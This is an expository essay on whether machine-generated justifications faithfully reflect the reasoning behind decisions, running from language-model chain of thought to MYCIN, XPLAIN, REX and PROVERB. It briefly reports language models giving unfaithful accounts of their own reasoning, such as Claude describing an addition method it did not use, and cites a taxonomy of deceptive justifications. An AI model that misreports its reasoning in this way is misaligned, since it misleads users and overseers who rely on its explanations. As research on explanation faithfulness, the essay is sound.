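# When machine-generated justifications faithfully convey the reasoning behind a decision

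## What a machine's justification can be faithful to

A machine-generated justification is the text a computer system gives people to support a decision or action. Programs have produced such text since the 1970s, when early medical expert systems could print the rules behind a diagnosis. Today language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, will explain almost any answer on request. People use these explanations to decide whether to accept a result, to contest it, or to repair the program. All of these uses depend on how well the justification matches the reasoning that produced the decision, a property researchers call fidelity or faithfulness.

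### Right, supported, faithful

A justification is faithful if it reports how the machine reached its decision. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with whether the decision is right and whether the justification supports it, but any one of the three can hold without the others.

A hypothetical program reads wrist X-rays. Fractures happened to cluster on Tuesdays in the scans it learned from, and it now decides by the date alone. One Tuesday it reports a fracture. If the wrist is broken and the program's justification cites the patient's left-handedness, the decision is right, but the justification neither supports it nor reports its cause. If the wrist is sound and the justification cites a dark line across the bone, which is actually the channel of a blood vessel, the justification supports the decision, since a dark line is good evidence of a fracture. But the decision is wrong, and the line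 played no part in it. If the wrist is sound and the justification cites the date, it is entirely faithful to how the program decided but gives no good reason to believe the wrist is broken.

Most philosophers draw a similar distinction for people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. They separate normative reasons, which a well-informed and impartial observer would see as favouring an action, from motivating reasons, which the person took to favour it and acted on. Support concerns normative reasons, while fidelity concerns something closer to motivating reasons, though a machine's "motive" may be only the computation that determined the output.

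In real systems, too, a justification can show that an answer is right without describing how the system reached it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model computed the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel, and together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method proves the answer is correct, but the model did not use it. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, suggest that the model learned to add through one process and learned to describe addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training text.

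Nobody could have caught that error by reading, because people expect addition to involve carrying the 1. Plausibility is how convincing a justification is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping plausibility and faithfulness separate. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. That argument holds for a neural network, but not for a system whose steps anyone can look up.

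A justification can be useful or plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon get better at appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the program reached its answers. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they called the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Southwick had raised a similar concern in *Explaining reasoning* (1991), observing that an explanation may leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it.

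### What the machine leaves behind

To check fidelity directly, a reader needs a reasoning record, a stored account of the steps that produced a decision. This record may be a formal proof, a list of applied rules or a graph of arguments. A rule-based system can save every rule it applies, so a reader can compare the justification with that list. Mathematics has the strictest records. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Informalisation turns formal statements and proofs into ordinary mathematical prose, and autoformalisation uses AI to do the reverse.

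A language model has no complete record that people can read. To produce each token, a small piece of text, it passes long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic. An engineer can save all of those numbers, but people could make almost no sense of them because, as Lindsey and colleagues explain, a single neuron typically takes part in many unrelated functions. They therefore built a substitute model from 30 million components that are easier to interpret and traced the links among them. This gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

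In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent three kinds of tool for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of these tools than it did from the transcript alone.

People can read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. This text can shape the answer, since the model works from everything written so far. But it doesn't record the computation behind each token, and tests have repeatedly found influences on answers that it leaves out. An explanation written after the answer is even further removed from the original computation, because it is a reconstruction produced by a separate process.

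Some loss is therefore unavoidable. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that putting such widely distributed computation into sequential prose requires compression and selection, and that critics often mistake the resulting incompleteness for unfaithfulness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the critics' side in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, but they accept that a chain of thought can be faithful without spelling out every internal computation, so the dispute is over what it can leave out.

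### One refused loan

In a hypothetical points scheme, every loan applicant starts at 100 points, and the lender refuses anyone who ends below 60. One applicant loses 21 points because her repayments are high relative to her income, 20 for her postcode, 2 for a short time in her job and 1 for a missed payment. She ends with 56, so the lender refuses her.

An input is a decisive factor if changing it alone would have changed the decision. Without the repayment deduction she would have 77 points, and without the postcode deduction 76, so each is decisive. With both small deductions removed, she would have 59 and still be refused, so neither of those is decisive. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed using this reasoning to explain automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for another result, ideally with as small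 a change as possible. It describes how the scheme decides, so the postcode is decisive even if it is a poor guide to whether she would repay.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of facts about a case that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. An applicant must lose more than 40 points to fall below 60. Repayments and postcode together take off 41 points, and no combination that leaves out either of them reaches 40, so these two facts are the only sufficient reason for the refusal. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has exactly one sufficient reason, as this one does.

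Now the lender has to write a letter. Citing a bankruptcy would be false, because the scheme made no deduction for one. If the lender writes "repayments high relative to income" instead of adding up her repayments and dividing them by her income, that is abstraction, which means replacing several smaller steps with the one larger step they establish. Leaving out the missed payment is omission, which means leaving a step, premise or factor out of a justification.

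An omission can be harmless, or it can mislead even when everything the letter says is true. Two changes to the applicant's case show the difference. If she had moved to a postcode with no deduction, she would have 76 points and get the loan. If she had kept her old job, she would have 58 points and still be refused. (Another job change at the same pay would leave her on 56.) The table assumes a reader who believes each letter and expects a refusal when, and only when, all the deductions it lists apply. The last two columns count the reader's mistakes, first when one of her four deductions is removed and then over all 16 combinations of the four.

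| Deductions in the letter | Forecast if she had moved house (truth: loan) | Forecast if she had kept her old job (truth: refusal) | Mistakes in 4 single changes | Mistakes in 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, without points | Loan | Loan (wrong) | 2 | 3 |
| Repayments and postcode | Loan | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Repayments alone | Refusal (wrong) | Refusal | 1 | 4 |
| Short time in job and missed payment | Refusal (wrong) | Loan (wrong) | 4 | 6 |

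The letter listing only the two decisive deductions is better than the one listing all four, which wrongly suggests that she was refused the loan partly because of her job change. Printing the points and the 60-point limit beside the four deductions would correct this completely. The shorter letter doesn't mislead its reader about who gets a loan, and omits only how far the applicant fell short.

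If the letter mentions only her repayments, she might spend years paying down debt when moving across town would have been enough, and she would never learn that her postcode counted. An auditor with many such letters could take the cases where a factor changed the decision and calculate the share whose justifications mention that factor, called the disclosure rate. If the postcode changed the decision in 50 refusals and 10 of those letters mention it, the rate is 20%.

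The letter with the two small deductions is the worst, although every statement in it is true. Its reader would be wrong about what each of the four single changes would do. An applicant who followed it by staying in her job and clearing her payment record would raise her score to 59 and be refused again.

Small factors are not always safe to drop. If the lender refused only people below 58, her short time in the job would become decisive, because those 2 points would raise her score from 56 to the limit. A justification sometimes also needs factors that are not decisive. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college applicant, Greg, who passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. Their classifier requires the exam plus at least one further qualification. Greg would still get in if he lacked one of his other two, so neither is decisive. A letter that listed only decisive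 factors would mention just the exam, and its reader would wrongly expect passing the exam to be enough for admission.

In a language model, a factor can also be more or less decisive, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

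In practice, a shortened account can be hard to distinguish from a false one. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, distinguishes fabricated justifications, omissions, and arguments that stress the supporting considerations and play down the rest. Barez and colleagues distinguish explanations that are "actively misleading" from those that are "lossy, not false", and they classify hidden shortcuts like the one in Claude's addition as lossy. That seems generous, because the model described a method it did not use.

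### Prediction as a standard, and its rivals

The four letters suggest a standard: a justification should let its reader predict how the decision would change if the facts did. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, state nearly the same principle for language models. Their illustration is a pair of heart patients who differ only in age and receive different answers, so that a faithful explanation ought to mention age. To measure this, they had other models predict a model's answers on similar cases, first without its explanation and then with it, and computed

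gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative gain means the explanation misleads. In the loan scheme, a reader with no letter who always guessed "loan" would be right in 12 of the 16 combinations. Against that baseline, the letter with the decisive pair scores 1, the bare list of four 0.25, repayments alone 0, and the small pair −0.5.

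Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, Mayne and colleagues found average gains between 11% and 37%, but 5–15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one such case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, yet it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

Prediction is one candidate standard, but it has a serious weakness because it tests behaviour rather than the process behind it, which is what fidelity concerns. Claude's inaccurate account of carrying the 1 would not lead anyone to predict its sums wrongly. The results of Mayne and colleagues show the same weakness. When they swapped in explanations that a different model had written for the same answer, the gains in prediction fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36%. The drop is some evidence that models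 can report on themselves, but most of the gain required no access to the original model's reasoning.

The test also depends on who makes the prediction. *A Little of That Human Touch* (Rago, 2024) counts faithfulness among the measures that concern only the AI model, but a prediction test also involves a reader, who may ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models as the readers. On several datasets, the models scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the names of the possible answers, and explanations added little. A small gain can therefore mean that the explanation was poor or that the reader ignored it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) accordingly treats predictability for a human or AI judge as a special case of faithfulness.

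Other standards apply to the reasoning itself. Barez and colleagues require that each step matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the steps, that no critical cause be missing, and that the reasoning be sound. Soundness fits poorly in that list, as they partly concede, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include the bad reasoning. It belongs with support. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a different test for chains of thought. The text must contain the information behind the answer, nothing relevant in the prompt may influence the answer without going through the text, and changing the text must change the answer. A refusal letter written after the decision fails the last condition even if it is accurate, because editing the letter can't change the score.

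These standards can give conflicting results for the same text. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that accepted measures sometimes rank two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures they examine are sufficiency, which tests whether the decision stays the same when only the cited factors are kept, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether it changes when they are removed. The letter that cites only repayments fails the sufficiency test, because that deduction alone leaves 79 points, enough for a loan. It passes the comprehensiveness test, because removing the deduction gives 77 points, which is also enough for a loan.

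The prediction standard has the same problem. When only one thing changes at a time, the letter that mentions only repayments leads to one wrong prediction, while the bare list of four leads to two. Across all 16 combinations, the letter does worse, with four wrong predictions to the list's three.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must itself be justified by the explanation's purpose. The single changes are most useful to an applicant deciding what to change next, while a regulator comparing very different applicants needs the wider set. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise proposed replacing strict faithfulness, which they expected nobody to achieve, with degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and inputs. The law has not settled the matter either. American credit rules require lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, but according to *The Hidden Assumptions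 Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), neither the statutes nor the regulation defines that phrase well.

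## How expert systems explained themselves, 1975 to 1993

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on diagnosing infections and choosing antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. Many rules gave their conclusion a certainty factor, a number that reaches 1 when the premises make the conclusion certain. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism causing an infection. It looked up the rules that could meet the goal, and whenever a rule depended on a fact MYCIN lacked, finding that fact became a new goal. It could get some facts only by asking the doctor, who might reasonably wonder why it was asking a particular question.

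MYCIN's explanations began with a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had given MYCIN a RULE command, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a doctor. Randall Davis then changed RULE to WHY, added a second command called HOW, and built a "history tree" that both commands used. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes this tree as a record of each goal, the rules MYCIN tried for it, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed. MYCIN generated its explanations directly from this record of its reasoning.

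### Climbing and descending the rules

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) includes part of a MYCIN consultation about J. Smith, a patient with bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Three rules lead MYCIN to ask, as its twenty-third question, whether Smith is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection.

| Rule | If | Then |
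|---|---|---|
| 343 | The patient is not a compromised host | The patient is not immunosuppressed (certain) |
| 395 | The patient is not immunosuppressed | The patient has not received corticosteroids (certain) |
| 543 | The infection is bacterial meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids | The cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* |

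When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints Rule 343, because the answer to its question will help settle whether Smith is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up Rule 395, and a third brings up Rule 543. Each WHY moves one rule up the chain of reasoning, and after three the doctor can see that the question about Smith's general health helps determine which bacteria to suspect. The doctor can also see that a "no" would rule out steroids, and therefore Rule 543, but that a "yes" would leave the matter open, because Rule 343 covers only patients who are not compromised hosts.

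The doctor answers no, and Rule 543 fails. HOW questions go back down the chain of reasoning. When the user later asks how MYCIN knew that Smith had not received steroids, MYCIN cites Rule 395 and question 23, and when asked about question 23, it cites Rule 343. In another exchange, printed by Scott and colleagues, MYCIN replies "You said so" when HOW reaches a fact that the doctor had typed in.

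This is hard to fault as a report of what the program did. But in MYCIN, WHY could only request the rule that needed the fact and the goal that the rule served. Davis himself pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer the question in any other sense.

### What a faithful trace left out

When Clancey adapted MYCIN's rules for GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students, he found that students could read each rule but couldn't learn why anyone should believe it or why MYCIN applied the rules in the order it did.

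Some premises in MYCIN's explanations only controlled which questions the program asked. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain causes of bacterial meningitis, and one of its premises is that the patient is over 17. This premise stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but a student might conclude that age is part of the evidence. Both kinds of premise had the same form in the rule language, and therefore in the English version.

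The order of questions was just as hard to interpret. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was only because rule 535 comes before rule 543. The order of premises within a rule, however, often mattered a great deal. MYCIN established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. This is a sensible strategy to teach, but the program did not identify it as a strategy, so a reader of the trace could not tell whether the order was deliberate or an accident of rule numbering.

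Even MYCIN's certainty factors needed interpreting. Clancey found that a figure such as 0.4 in a causal rule, though it looks like a probability, generally combined the likelihood of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing treatment.

The largest gap in MYCIN's explanations was the medical justification for its rules. One rule reads, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not include this reason, because it is the same for every patient and the program could choose drugs correctly without it. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively.

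MYCIN's trace was therefore faithful to the program but left out the medical reasoning behind its rules. Adding that reasoning afterwards risks giving an explanation that is plausible, in the sense used earlier, but false. Clancey gives an example from medical folklore. Students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited that explanation, though it remains a good way to remember the rule.

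One response to these complaints was to print less. Southwick describes how Davis's program TEIRESIAS treated near-certain rules as common knowledge and let users leave them out. That works for definitions, but it can also remove steps that an explanation needs. Rules 343 and 395, for example, are both certain. Without them, a doctor who asked the reason for MYCIN's question about a compromised host would get a rule about steroids, with nothing to show how the two are connected.

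*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a prototype that chose which steps to include in an explanation by their difficulty. The prototype held a chain of seven links from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones, and each concept in the chain had a complexity rating. For a user who claimed an expertise of 3 out of 10, it gave two links, saying that the overactive glands raise calcium in the blood and that the raised calcium causes stones. If the user asked for more detail, it gave four links, adding the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

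This is a clear case of abstraction, since the longer chain establishes the shorter one. However, both versions state each link without qualification, although the stored links had certainty factors from 0.5 to 1. Multiplying the factors along the whole chain, as MYCIN's scheme did, gives about 0.22. A reader of either version would learn the right steps but not how weakly the steps together support the conclusion.

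### Keeping the reasons for each rule

Omitting steps from an explanation could not supply reasoning that had never been written into the program. Clancey rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stored its strategy separately from its medical facts, as general instructions such as pursuing any unusual causes of a disease. According to Southwick, a user who asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital could now learn that the program was looking into the medical history to round out its information. The rebuilding took many hours of consultation with the original authors, who had to help work out the purpose of their own rules.

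William Swartout's XPLAIN, which he described in 1981, recorded the reasons behind a program while the program was being built, so they did not have to be unravelled afterward. According to Southwick, the developer supplied a domain model, made up of facts and causal relationships, and then a set of domain principles, rather than writing the rules directly. Each principle had a goal, a rationale specifying when it applied, and a method for achieving the goal. A program called the Writer broke the top-level goal into smaller and smaller goals until it reached steps a computer could execute. It recorded every refinement, and the explanations drew on that record as well as on the trace of the finished program.

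Swartout's own example was a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, but the tetracycline rule shows how his approach would work. The domain model would contain the facts that tetracycline settles in growing bone and discolours teeth. A principle for choosing safe drugs would have the rationale "this drug causes an undesirable change in this kind of patient" and the method "do not prescribe it". The Writer would find that tetracycline and young children fit the rationale, produce the rule, and store the connection between the rule and those facts. When a doctor asked why the program was withholding tetracycline, the explainer could use that connection to answer that the drug discolours young children's teeth.

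When treating a patient, the finished program would check only the child's age and never consider teeth. The explanation would still be faithful to how the rule came about, because the Writer would not have produced it without the fact about teeth. That gives the explanation a much firmer basis than a reason somebody thinks of years later.

An explanation that gave only the reason for a rule could still mislead a doctor about what the program would do. Clancey points out that a doctor who knows the reason for not giving children tetracycline, which is that it discolours their teeth, also knows to break the rule when the infection might kill the child. A doctor who read only that reason might expect the program to make the same exception, but it wouldn't, because its rule checks only the patient's age. Doctors need to know the rule to predict what the program will do, and the reason to judge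 when to overrule it.

The Explainable Expert Systems project, or EES, extended Swartout's approach by adding explicit knowledge about how to reason and definitions of the terms used. In 1998 Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues noted in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers had not been eager to adopt it. EES required developers to write down their knowledge in a more abstract form than the reasoning needed, and they had little reason to do so if they only wanted a system that gave good answers.

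### Building a second path to the answer

Michael Wick and William Thompson argue in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992) that existing explanations were little more than traces, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They say a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information. Their system, REX, did this as a separate task. As Barzilay and colleagues describe it, the expert system first reached its conclusion in the usual way, and then a second process, with its own knowledge of the subject, built a causal chain from the case data to that conclusion.

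Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the path the expert system followed the line of reasoning and the path the explainer builds the line of explanation. A trace depends entirely on the line of reasoning. In a reconstruction, the two lines can diverge because the explainer looks for plausible connections between the parts of the reasoning it has observed. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, separated the two further with an explainer that ignored the planner's trace and could cite information the planner had not used. PROVERB, a program that turned machine-found proofs into prose, also used reconstruction.

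An experimental program that Clancey describes shows how far apart the two lines can be. It was not REX, but it too explained MYCIN's rules using knowledge that MYCIN did not have. Its basis was the usual course of an infection: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For Rule 535, MYCIN's line of reasoning was a checklist:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence.
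3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions held, the rule suggested the bacterium *Diplococcus* with a certainty of 0.3. The explanation was instead that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, because the patient breathes in secretions, and also weakens the patient's defenses against infection. A reader who knows that *Diplococcus* lives in the mouth and throat, and can travel from the lungs through the blood, can then understand why alcoholism matters.

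This explanation is plainly better medicine than the checklist, but MYCIN's reasoning did not involve the lungs. The explanation also omits the patient's age, because Clancey's program removed screening premises before it wrote anything. That omission is harmless for most patients, but for a 16-year-old alcoholic, the rule fails only because of age. Someone who had read only the clearer explanation would expect the rule to apply.

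Wick defends reconstruction mainly by comparing it to how human experts explain themselves. Experts can't recall many details of how they solved a problem, so they combine fragments of memory with other knowledge, such as what the textbooks contain. He suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. Reconstruction would also let engineers choose whatever reasoning method worked best, since the explainer could substitute a simpler one for users who couldn't follow the original. And an explainer that tried to justify a rule learned from experience might find exceptions that the learning system had missed.

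The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because human experts reconstruct their reasoning for lack of a complete record, and MYCIN had one. If experts' accounts of their own thinking are partly textbook material, that is a reason to treat them with care, and it hardly justifies building machines that produce more of them. Claude's textbook account of carrying the 1 is this kind of reconstruction.

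In *Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems* (1993), Swartout and Johanna Moore took the opposing position and proposed five criteria for an explanation facility: fidelity, understandability, sufficiency, low construction overhead and efficiency. Sufficiency means that the system holds enough knowledge to answer users' questions. Fidelity requires an explanation to draw on the same knowledge the system reasons with. By that standard, a reconstruction is unfaithful wherever it relies on separate knowledge, however well it reads. The criteria also show why no single approach prevailed. MYCIN's trace was faithful and took little work to build, but it failed on understandability and sufficiency. EES improved on both but took more work to build than most developers would accept.

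REX's explainer was a separate problem-solver, but it started with the conclusion and looked for a way to reach it, so its agreement was not an independent second opinion. Success shows only that a plausible line of reasoning leads to the diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can have one too. A doctor would learn more from a failure, because it would mean that the explainer could find nothing in its medical knowledge to connect the findings with the diagnosis.

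Barzilay and colleagues also raised a practical objection. REX had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning, such as finding causal chains. For their own program, which advised software engineers on security, they designed a simpler model of the subject purely for explanation, which the expert system filled in as it reasoned. This removed the need for a second problem-solver, but they still had to decide what to leave out. The reasoning component treated the prevention of damage as a relation among five things, including the kinds of damage that would negate the defence. The corresponding relation in the explanation model linked only the defence and the damage it prevents, so an engineer could not learn from it when a recommended defence would stop working.

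### What physicians asked for

The case for this work rested partly on a survey. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) questioned 146 physicians about computer systems that give medical advice. Eighty-five had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were the 41% who responded from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

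The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a system should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that systems should be able to explain their diagnostic and treatment decisions, with an average of 1.42. Being portable and available at any time came second, at 1.14. On average, the physicians did not demand that systems never make an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) or an error in treatment planning (−0.25). Half of the course's participants filled in the form again afterward. They demanded more of such systems overall but ranked the demands in the same order.

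Wick later cited the survey for the claim that users' acceptance of a system depends critically on its ability to explain itself. That claim goes beyond the survey, in which Teach and Shortliffe measured what doctors said they wanted, not how they used an actual system. The sample was also narrow, since nearly all of the course participants were academics or had academic affiliations, and the comparison group came from a similar population. The two researchers concede in a footnote that they therefore cannot generalise with certainty to American physicians. They are more confident in their recommendations, where they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

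More importantly for the dispute over reconstruction, none of the 15 statements addressed whether an explanation should match the program's actual reasoning. A doctor who strongly agreed that systems should explain their decisions might have wanted MYCIN's rules, Swartout's reasons or Wick and Thompson's new path. Ye and Johnson's later experiment compared how different kinds of explanation affected users. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and a reconstruction can be both without being faithful to the program's reasoning.

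## Turning machine-found proofs into readable text, 1976 to 2017

Researchers could test reconstruction more cleanly on mathematical proofs than on medical advice. A program that proves a theorem can leave a complete record of its argument, and anyone who shortens or rearranges that record can check whether the result is still a proof. From the mid-1970s, researchers wrote programs that turned such records into English. Like MYCIN's traces, the text from the early programs was accurate but hard to follow.

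Most of these programs started from natural deduction, a form of proof that the logician Gerhard Gentzen proposed in 1935. Each line of a natural deduction proof is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a small set of rules, most of which add or remove a single logical word. For example, one may infer A from "A and B", B from "if A then B" together with A, and "a has property P" from "everything has property P". To prove "if A then B", one assumes A, derives B, and drops the assumption. Steps this small are easy to follow, but even a simple theorem can need hundreds of them.

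### A sentence for every step

Each line of a proof has to come after the lines it depends on, but independent lines can come in any order. EXPOUND, a program Daniel Chester described in 1976, built a graph of these dependencies and used it to put the lines in a coherent order, according to *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable, 1999). It then translated the steps one at a time by filling in templates. To shorten the text, it left out certain kinds of small step wherever they occurred, or mentioned them without the details.

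The weakness of this method shows up in an inference that people would hardly notice making. If a is a member of the set U, and U is a subset of F, then a is a member of F. By definition, one set is a subset of another if and only if every member of the first is also a member of the second. Huang (1994), in *Human Oriented Proof Presentation*, shows that natural deduction needs five steps to get from this definition and the two premises to the conclusion:

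| Step | Line | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U is a subset of F if and only if, for every x, if x is in U then x is in F | Apply the definition to U and F |
| 2 | If U is a subset of F then, for every x, if x is in U then x is in F | Keep one direction of "if and only if" |
| 3 | For every x, if x is in U then x is in F | Use the premise that U is a subset of F |
| 4 | If a is in U, then a is in F | Apply line 3 to a |
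| 5 | a is in F | Use the premise that a is in U |

A template for each rule would produce five sentences, most of them about taking apart an "if" or an "every". Huang complained that such text keeps the reader's attention on the handling of symbols, and that in a realistic proof the details "submerge the central line of reasoning". Leaving out steps by type, as EXPOUND did, could help only partly, because the same rule may be a formality in one place and the decisive step in another.

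### Rebuilding the proof

Huang developed PROVERB at Saarland University in Germany in the early 1990s. Huang took from REX the idea that explaining a result is a separate problem from finding it, and PROVERB rebuilt each proof before putting it into words.

The theorem prover that PROVERB worked with used resolution, a method that assumes the theorem is false and combines statements until they produce a contradiction. Other software converted the resulting proof into natural deduction before PROVERB received it. The two forms do not correspond step by step, so, as Huang acknowledged, the conversion virtually amounts to proving the theorem again with as much help as possible from the original proof.

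PROVERB then raised the natural deduction proof to what Huang called the assertion level, where a single step applies a definition or a theorem. The five lines in the table collapse into one:

*a* is in U, and U is a subset of F; therefore *a* is in F, by the definition of subset.

Huang chose this level after studying textbooks, where most steps are justified this way. One definition can support several different steps. For instance, if a is in U but not in F, the definition of subset also implies that U is not a subset of F.

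PROVERB found these larger steps by working backwards from the theorem. For each line, it collected the definitions and theorems used in the line's proof. It then searched the lines underneath for premises that would give the line in a single application of one of those definitions or theorems. If it found some, it connected the line straight to them. Where several shortcuts were possible, it took the one that removed the most lines. At the end it deleted everything the theorem no longer depended on.

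This procedure removes detours as well as small steps. Huang's *PROVERB* (1994) gives a roundabout version of the subset inference, of the kind that machines produce. This version assumes that the element is not in F, derives a contradiction from the premise that it is in U, and concludes that it is in F. PROVERB replaces all of this with the same single step as before. A reader who expanded that step would produce the direct argument in the table, which the machine had not used.

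The detours could make up most of a proof. In Huang's main example, PROVERB reduced a machine-generated proof of 134 lines to 15. When Huang expanded the assertion-level steps again by the most natural route, the proof had 43 lines. So roughly three-quarters of the shortening came from removing detours, and the rest from abstraction.

PROVERB's text was therefore an unreliable history of how the machine had argued, but a much better account of what the theorem depended on. PROVERB could draw only on definitions and theorems used in the input proof, and on lines that had led to the conclusion. Kühn and Birk's explainer for lathe plans had no such limit. Huang had considered letting PROVERB use any formula valid at that point in the proof. This might have led to better proofs, but the search could have become unmanageable. The restriction was for efficiency, but it also prevented PROVERB from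 justifying a theorem with anything unconnected to the original proof.

The method worked well on direct proofs, typically shortening neatly written ones by about two thirds. It shortened proofs that consisted mainly of deriving contradictions by only about a third, and what remained was still mostly small logical steps, too tedious to read.

### Deciding what comes next

Once PROVERB had a shorter proof, it had to order the steps for presentation. Huang combined two ways of doing this in *Planning Argumentative Texts*, on the theory that people plan some of what they say and improvise the rest.

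The planned part used standard patterns for presenting proofs. Suppose a proof first establishes "F or G", then shows that Q follows from F and also from G. PROVERB had a pattern that presented the argument for "F or G", announced the case in which F holds, presented that case, and then did the same for G. A more explicit version first stated that the proof would consider two cases. Where no pattern dictated the order of two branches, PROVERB could put the shorter one first, since a writer then has to remember the postponed branch for less time.

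When no pattern applied, PROVERB chose a next step that involved the same objects as the line it had just presented. After a statement about a and b, for example, it chose another fact about a and b over a fact about b and c, which would have introduced c while there was still something to say about a.

These choices affect how easily a reader follows the proof, but every order PROVERB could choose respected the dependencies between lines, so reordering is one of the safer changes to make to a proof. A reader could still mistake the order for the one in which the machine found the steps, much as a reader could read too much into MYCIN's traces.

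### What PROVERB left unsaid

PROVERB next determined how much of each step to put into words. An assertion-level step has premises, a conclusion, and a definition or theorem that connects them. PROVERB always stated the conclusion, but it could state a premise, omit it, or hint at it through another part of the sentence. For example, "by the definition of unit element" hints at an earlier statement that some element is a unit.

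For premises, the choice depended on how recently the text had mentioned the premise and whether the reader would still have that part of the proof in mind. The parts still in mind were the current subproof, the subproof immediately enclosing it, and the conclusion of a subproof just completed within the current one.

| | Mentioned recently | Not mentioned recently |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the proof still in mind | Omit | Hint if possible, otherwise state |
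| Another part of the proof | Hint if possible, otherwise omit | State |

PROVERB left out definitions and theorems that readers were expected to know. In a proof about groups, it omitted the definition of subset, which is basic set theory, but named or hinted at definitions from group theory.

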